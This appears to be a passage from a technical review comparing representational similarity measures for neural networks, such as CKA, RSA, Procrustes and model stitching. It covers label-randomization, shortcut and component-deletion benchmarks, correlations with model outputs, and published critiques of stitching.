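Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour can differ in their internal processes, and that this may confound the results. They reply that the test still shows whether a measure can recover the groups from the representations alone. This is a fair defence if the test is meant to assess sensitivity to training conditions, and by that standard magnitude difference deserves its score of 1.00. But passing the test doesn't prove that a measure detects shared features.

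They also tested only the last hidden layer and did not explore how preprocessing or each measure's settings affect the results. The comparison of the two Procrustes distances suggests that preprocessing alone could change many of the rankings.

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) ranks measures by how well they separate families of vision models with different architectures or training methods. RSA ranked first, as it did in a similar comparison by Wu and colleagues. In the label randomization test, RSA passes in only six of 30 settings, two of them with SmolLM2. These results are compatible because a measure can be very sensitive to architecture and training method without grouping networks by the noise in their labels. *Measuring the Measures* concludes that measures which preserve geometry discriminate best, but this need not hold when the groups differ only in their labels.

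*From Layers to Networks* (2026) reuses the benchmark's trained models, code and evaluation rules to test a measure that compares whole networks across many layers. Its main comparison uses the tests that relate similarity to differences in accuracy and output. It would also be worth testing a whole-network measure on the label randomization groups, but the scores would be harder to interpret because early layers may be similar regardless of the labels. Including those layers could make the groups look more similar even if the measure is no less accurate.

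## Tests against behaviour and known features

A label randomization test varies how much of a pattern the labels contain, but every group of networks that can learn a pattern learns the same one. Klabunde and colleagues also ran their 24 measures on networks that had learned to use different parts of the input. To produce these networks, they added a shortcut to the training data, a simple cue that reveals the label.

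### The shortcut test

In the vision version, the shortcut was a small coloured dot at a random position in each image, with one colour for each of the 100 classes. One group of five networks trained on images whose dots always had the right colour for the class. For a second group the colour was right 75% of the time, and for a third it was random. Klabunde and colleagues then tested all the networks on the same images, with randomly coloured dots. Networks that relied on the dot lost accuracy, which confirmed that the groups had learned to use different features.

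The scoring is the same as for label randomization. The table compares the AUPRC of the two tests for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, where random scores would get 0.22 on average.

| Measure | Label randomization | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Aligned cosine | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.81 | 0.99 |
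| Intrinsic distance (IMD) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Table difference | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Magnitude difference | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Table difference and magnitude difference, which compares only the lengths of the mean activation vectors, both go from perfect to poor, while Procrustes and RSA improve.

This is probably because label noise changes how strongly a network responds to images in general, and therefore the size and spread of its activations. In the shortcut test, every group of networks has a consistent pattern to learn, and the groups differ mainly in which images they treat alike. A network that uses the dot responds similarly to two images with red dots, while one that uses the objects responds similarly to two images of dogs. Magnitude difference can't detect this because it doesn't compare the networks' responses image by image.

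The shortcut test is also fairer to measures that do compare responses, because the networks in each group share a known feature, whereas networks trained on very noisy labels may have little in common. Suppose each network's table of similarities has a part that groups images by object, a part that groups them by dot colour, and a private part. The dots in the test images are random, so the object and dot parts are almost perpendicular. (The formula for chance CKA gives them a score of about 0.02 on 5,000 images.) Let $\theta_i$ describe network $i$'s mix of the two, from 0° for objects only to 90° for dots only, and let $a_i$ be the cosine between its table and that mix. Then

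$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=a_i a_j\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

When $a=0.8$ for every network and the groups are at 0°, 45° and 90°, pairs within a group score 0.64, pairs from neighbouring groups score 0.45, and pairs from the 0° and 90° groups score 0. The scores separate all three groups, including the one that ignores the objects.

The reversal extends beyond ResNet18. With the same pass mark of 0.90, orthogonal Procrustes passes in 18 of the 30 shortcut settings, compared with 8 for label randomization, and RSA passes in 17, compared with 6. Table difference passes in only 9 shortcut settings, compared with 20 for label randomization, and magnitude difference passes in 3, compared with 9.

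Two of the three remaining passes are on CIFAR-100, where the contrast does not hold. For ResNet18, magnitude difference scores 0.99 on the shortcut test and table difference scores 1.00. The dot has a diameter of 5, presumably in pixels, so it would cover about 2% of a CIFAR-100 image but 0.04% of an ImageNet-100 image. A more prominent dot may be easier to learn and so change the overall size of the activations more. Whatever the cause, a measure can pass the shortcut test without comparing features, so the row-shuffling control would be useful here too.

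A third test in the benchmark uses groups of networks trained on images with different amounts of random pixel noise. Its results are closer to those of the shortcut test. For ResNet18 on ImageNet-100, RSA scores 0.98, CKA 0.90 and Procrustes 0.71, while table difference scores 0.45 and magnitude difference 0.37.

### Weaker results for BERT

For BERT, the shortcut is a new token at the start of each sentence. On SST2, a film review dataset, the token indicated the correct label for 55.8%, 88.9% or 100% of the training sentences. The lowest rate is the share of the more common class. It could not be zero, because with only two classes, a model can infer the label from a token that is always wrong just as easily as from one that is always right.

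No measure does well on this version. The three neighbour measures each score 0.64, Procrustes scores 0.43 and CKA scores 0.38. The statistics that did best on label randomization still drop sharply. Concentricity difference falls from 0.96 to 0.27, and table difference falls from 0.91 to 0.37.

Networks trained with tokens that were right 88.9% and 100% of the time may be too similar to tell apart. A measure that separates one group perfectly but ranks the pairs among the other two at random would get an average AUPRC of about 0.57 and a conformity rate of about 0.83. Neighbour overlap does a little better, with 0.64 and 0.87. The different pretrained copies of BERT also add differences unrelated to the shortcut. SmolLM2, which has a single pretrained model, gives much clearer results on MNLI, with 1.00 for Procrustes and 0.94 for CKA.

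Even a perfect shortcut result doesn't establish that CKA and RSA can separate networks that use different cues on ordinary photographs, where cues usually go together. In the single-pixel experiments of Dujmović and colleagues, RSA gave high scores to networks that used different information, because the cue's layout matched the layout of the classes and stayed informative in the test images. Random dots remove that match, so CKA and RSA can separate networks that use the dot from networks that use the objects when the two cues vary independently.

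### Deleting principal components

In the shortcut test, the experimenter controls which features the networks use. Ding and colleagues instead damaged a representation and tested whether the measures detected the damage before the representation became less useful. They deleted the principal components of BERT's 768-dimensional last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from what was left. A measure detected the damage if its distance from the original representation exceeded the usual distance between two BERT copies with different random seeds.

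| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Measured by CKA, the damaged layer was no more different from the original than another seed's layer was until only about 23 dimensions were left. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

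A short calculation explains the order of CKA and Procrustes. Let the components have variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and keep the first $k$. The CKA between the original and the truncated representation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},$$

whereas the cosine after the best rotation, on which the Procrustes distance depends, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}}.$$

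CKA squares the variances, so small components barely affect it. If $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $1/i$, the top 23 of 768 components hold 52% of the variance but 97% of the sum of squared variances. Keeping only those 23 leaves CKA at 0.99, while the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.72.

The threshold also depends on how far apart a measure puts networks trained from different seeds. PWCCA puts them so far apart that Ding and colleagues count it as a failure of specificity, meaning that the measure reacts to changes that should not matter. The resulting high threshold makes it more impressive that PWCCA was the first measure to exceed its threshold.

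### When differences between seeds matter

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with rank correlations, judging each measure by how well its distances predicted differences in accuracy. The table gives the results for language models. In the last three rows, "behaviour" means accuracy on sentence pairs unlike those in the training data.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
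|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | reading sentiment from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | reading sentiment from the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

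The third row reports something close to a shortcut test, except that nobody planted the shortcut. The test uses 100 copies of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the test pairs, the two sentences share their words but the second does not follow from the first, so a network that relies on word overlap gets them wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across the copies, although they performed about equally well on ordinary sentences. All three measures, computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, partly tracked these differences.

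This result also weakens the case against PWCCA, whose sensitivity to random seeds looked like a flaw in the first test. Here, changing the seed changed the networks' behaviour, and PWCCA tracked those changes slightly better than the other two measures did. A test that treats all networks with the same training data as equivalent would penalize a measure for correctly detecting such differences.

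Every measure did poorly in the last two rows, and the results for images were also poor. For 100 small ResNets tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average rank correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Accuracies varied less in these sets than in the word-overlap set, which may partly explain the low correlations.

Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it always performs close to the best measure. It passes few label randomization tests, so the two approaches give conflicting results, but it does well on the shortcut test. Ding and colleagues also suggested comparing networks trained on shuffled and real labels as a future benchmark, three years before Klabunde and colleagues published such a benchmark.

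### Correlations with outputs

Two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues therefore also compared similarity scores with the networks' individual predictions. For each architecture and dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in random seed. They correlated the similarity of each pair's representations with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two networks' outputs, which measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. A positive value in the table means that networks with more similar representations gave more similar predictions.

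| Measure | ResNet18, ImageNet-100 | BERT, SST2 | ViT-L/32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Table difference | −0.41 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Magnitude difference | −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

For ResNet18, the two measures at the bottom of the table have perfect label randomization results but correlate negatively with outputs. For BERT, concentricity difference does almost as badly, with an AUPRC of 0.96 on label randomization but a correlation of −0.02 with outputs. These statistics evidently detect large differences in training but not the smaller differences between seeds that change predictions.

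The correlations for ViT-L/32 may be high because a few of the ten vision transformers trained badly, and nearly any measure could distinguish them from the rest. CKA also has a correlation of 0.90 with differences in accuracy for ViT-L/32, compared with −0.20 for ResNet18 on the same dataset.

Otherwise the correlations are modest, and some have the wrong sign. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, CKA has a correlation of −0.31 with the share of images for which two networks predict the same top class, so pairs with more similar representations tended to match less often. The 45 pairs come from only ten networks, each appearing in nine pairs, so the published significance levels probably overstate the evidence for both positive and negative correlations.

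Correlations between representational similarity and behavioural similarity are higher when the networks differ more. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' decisions in several ways, such as which classes they confused and which images they got right. For each representational measure, they then correlated the similarity scores between models with the similarities between their decisions.

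| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Mean CCA | 0.22 |

Some of the models were untrained versions of standard architectures, which could account for much of the ranking. Untrained models behave very differently from trained ones, so a measure that detected only this difference would already correlate with behaviour. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with an average $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at coarse differences between models. Repeating the analysis on only the trained models would show how much of the correlation remains.

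They also found that architecture hardly affects behaviour. The behavioural comparison that best separated convolutional networks from transformers had a $d'$ of only 0.61, while soft matching reached 1.61. A benchmark that ranks measures by how well they separate families of models could therefore favour a measure that responds to differences with little effect on what the models do.

### Stitching networks together

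Model stitching, which Bansal and colleagues used to compare early layers, joins the first $l$ layers of a network $A$, the sender, to the layers after $l$ of a network $B$, the receiver, through a small map $s$:

$$B_{>l}\circ s\circ A_{\le l}.$$

Only $s$ is trainable, and it is usually linear. If the combined network is about as accurate as $B$, the two networks count as similar at layer $l$. *Model Stitching* (2023) defends this approach by arguing that a loss of accuracy is easier to interpret than a geometric distance.

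Stitching can succeed between networks that use entirely different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds to train one network to classify the digit, with colour randomised, and another to classify the colour, with the digit randomised. They then stitched the two together using images in which each digit had its own colour, so either cue gave the right answer. When the colour network's representations were fed into the digit network, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone at every layer they tried.

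The colour network might still have passed on the shape of the digit without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, which contained no digits, and joined it to a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map using only the colour patches. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the combined network reached 100% at every layer.

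They replaced the sender with noise. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these into the digit network through a trained map. The resulting accuracy also matched the receiver's own. With larger networks, they joined a model trained on ImageNet to one trained to recognize birdsong.

Linear algebra explains why this is possible, at least just before the final classifier. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$ that are linearly independent, and let $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ be points that the receiver assigns to classes 1 to 10. Then some matrix $S$ satisfies

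$$S\mu_c=t_c\qquad\text{for } c=1,\dots,10,$$

and the combined network gets every class right. What the clusters stand for makes no difference. In earlier layers the map has less freedom, because it treats every position in the image in the same way, but the experiments show that it had enough.

### Replies to the stitching result

*Model Stitching* had already reported a similar odd result, that activations from late layers could replace those of much earlier ones. It explained this by suggesting that networks may keep more detail about an image than people assume. The noise experiment makes that explanation look unnecessary, since the noise contained no image.

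*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts that such results are misleading and attributes this to how stitching is used. Ordinary stitching ignores a network's invariances, which are the changes to an input that leave its response the same. For example, changing a 3 to an 8 on the same background changes the digit network's answer but not the colour network's. The paper therefore proposes a version of stitching that takes invariances into account. In the colour and digit case, testing the combined network on images where the two cues conflict could give much of the same benefit.

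Another option is to change the map's training objective. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training the map for task accuracy with direct matching, which trains it to reproduce the receiver's activations. Direct matching is stricter because the sender's activations must predict the variation within each class as well as the class itself. But if colour predicts the digit perfectly and the receiver's classes form tight clusters, there is little variation within each class to predict, and the colour network could still match well.

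A stitching map can also perform part of the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights. That control would probably have revealed the problem in the colour experiments, since even an untrained network responds differently to ten plain colours. The same paper uses kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, to bound the error after stitching. High alignment can therefore guarantee that stitching works, but stitching can also succeed without it.

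*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the narrower claim that stitching must work in both directions to establish that two representations are functionally similar. It defines functional similarity as containing identical information about the label, so that neither representation adds anything once the other is known. Stitching in one direction is not enough, because any layer can be stitched to a later layer of its own network using the layers in between, even if those layers discard information.

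By this definition, the colour and digit networks are similar on images where colour and digit always agree, as long as each encodes its own cue perfectly. Stitching is then a correct test of similarity with respect to labels, and Smith and colleagues' objection applies to using it as a test of shared features. This seems the best way to reconcile the two positions. It also limits what we can conclude from the earlier result that half of a network trained with 50% random labels works as well as half of a normally trained one. Both sets of layers supply what the task needs, but they may have different features.

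### Same function, different representation

Even in linear networks, similarity in function can differ from similarity in representation. In the earlier example with four photographs, networks A and C would give identical outputs if their output layers used only the cat-and-dog neuron, yet their CKA was 0.01. Networks A and B had different tasks but a CKA of 0.99.

*Not all solutions are created equal*, the analysis of deep linear networks described at the start, shows that such cases are part of a general pattern. If an invertible matrix $M$ turns a layer's activations $H$ into $HM$, the next layer can undo the change, but the table of similarities between inputs goes from $HH^\top$ to $HMM^\top H^\top$. If the layer's neurons are linearly independent, the table stays the same only when $M$ is a rotation or reflection. CKA, RSA and Procrustes can therefore give different scores to networks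 that behave identically on every input.

Trained networks may differ less than this freedom allows. Weight decay, for instance, shrinks the weights of neurons that the output doesn't use, because keeping them doesn't improve performance on the task. If A and C kept training with weight decay, their strong but unused neurons would fade until both networks responded only to the cat-and-dog difference, and their CKA would approach 1. Training settings can therefore change how similar two networks look without changing the function they compute.

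Bo and colleagues accept that networks can reach similar outputs through different internals, and do not count it against a measure if it gives such networks a low score. They want to rule out high scores for networks that behave differently. Such a score may still be correct, because the difference in behaviour may come entirely from the final classifying layer. They largely avoided this problem by training a new classifier on each representation, but their test therefore compares what a linear classifier can extract from each network, and the network itself may use the same activations differently.
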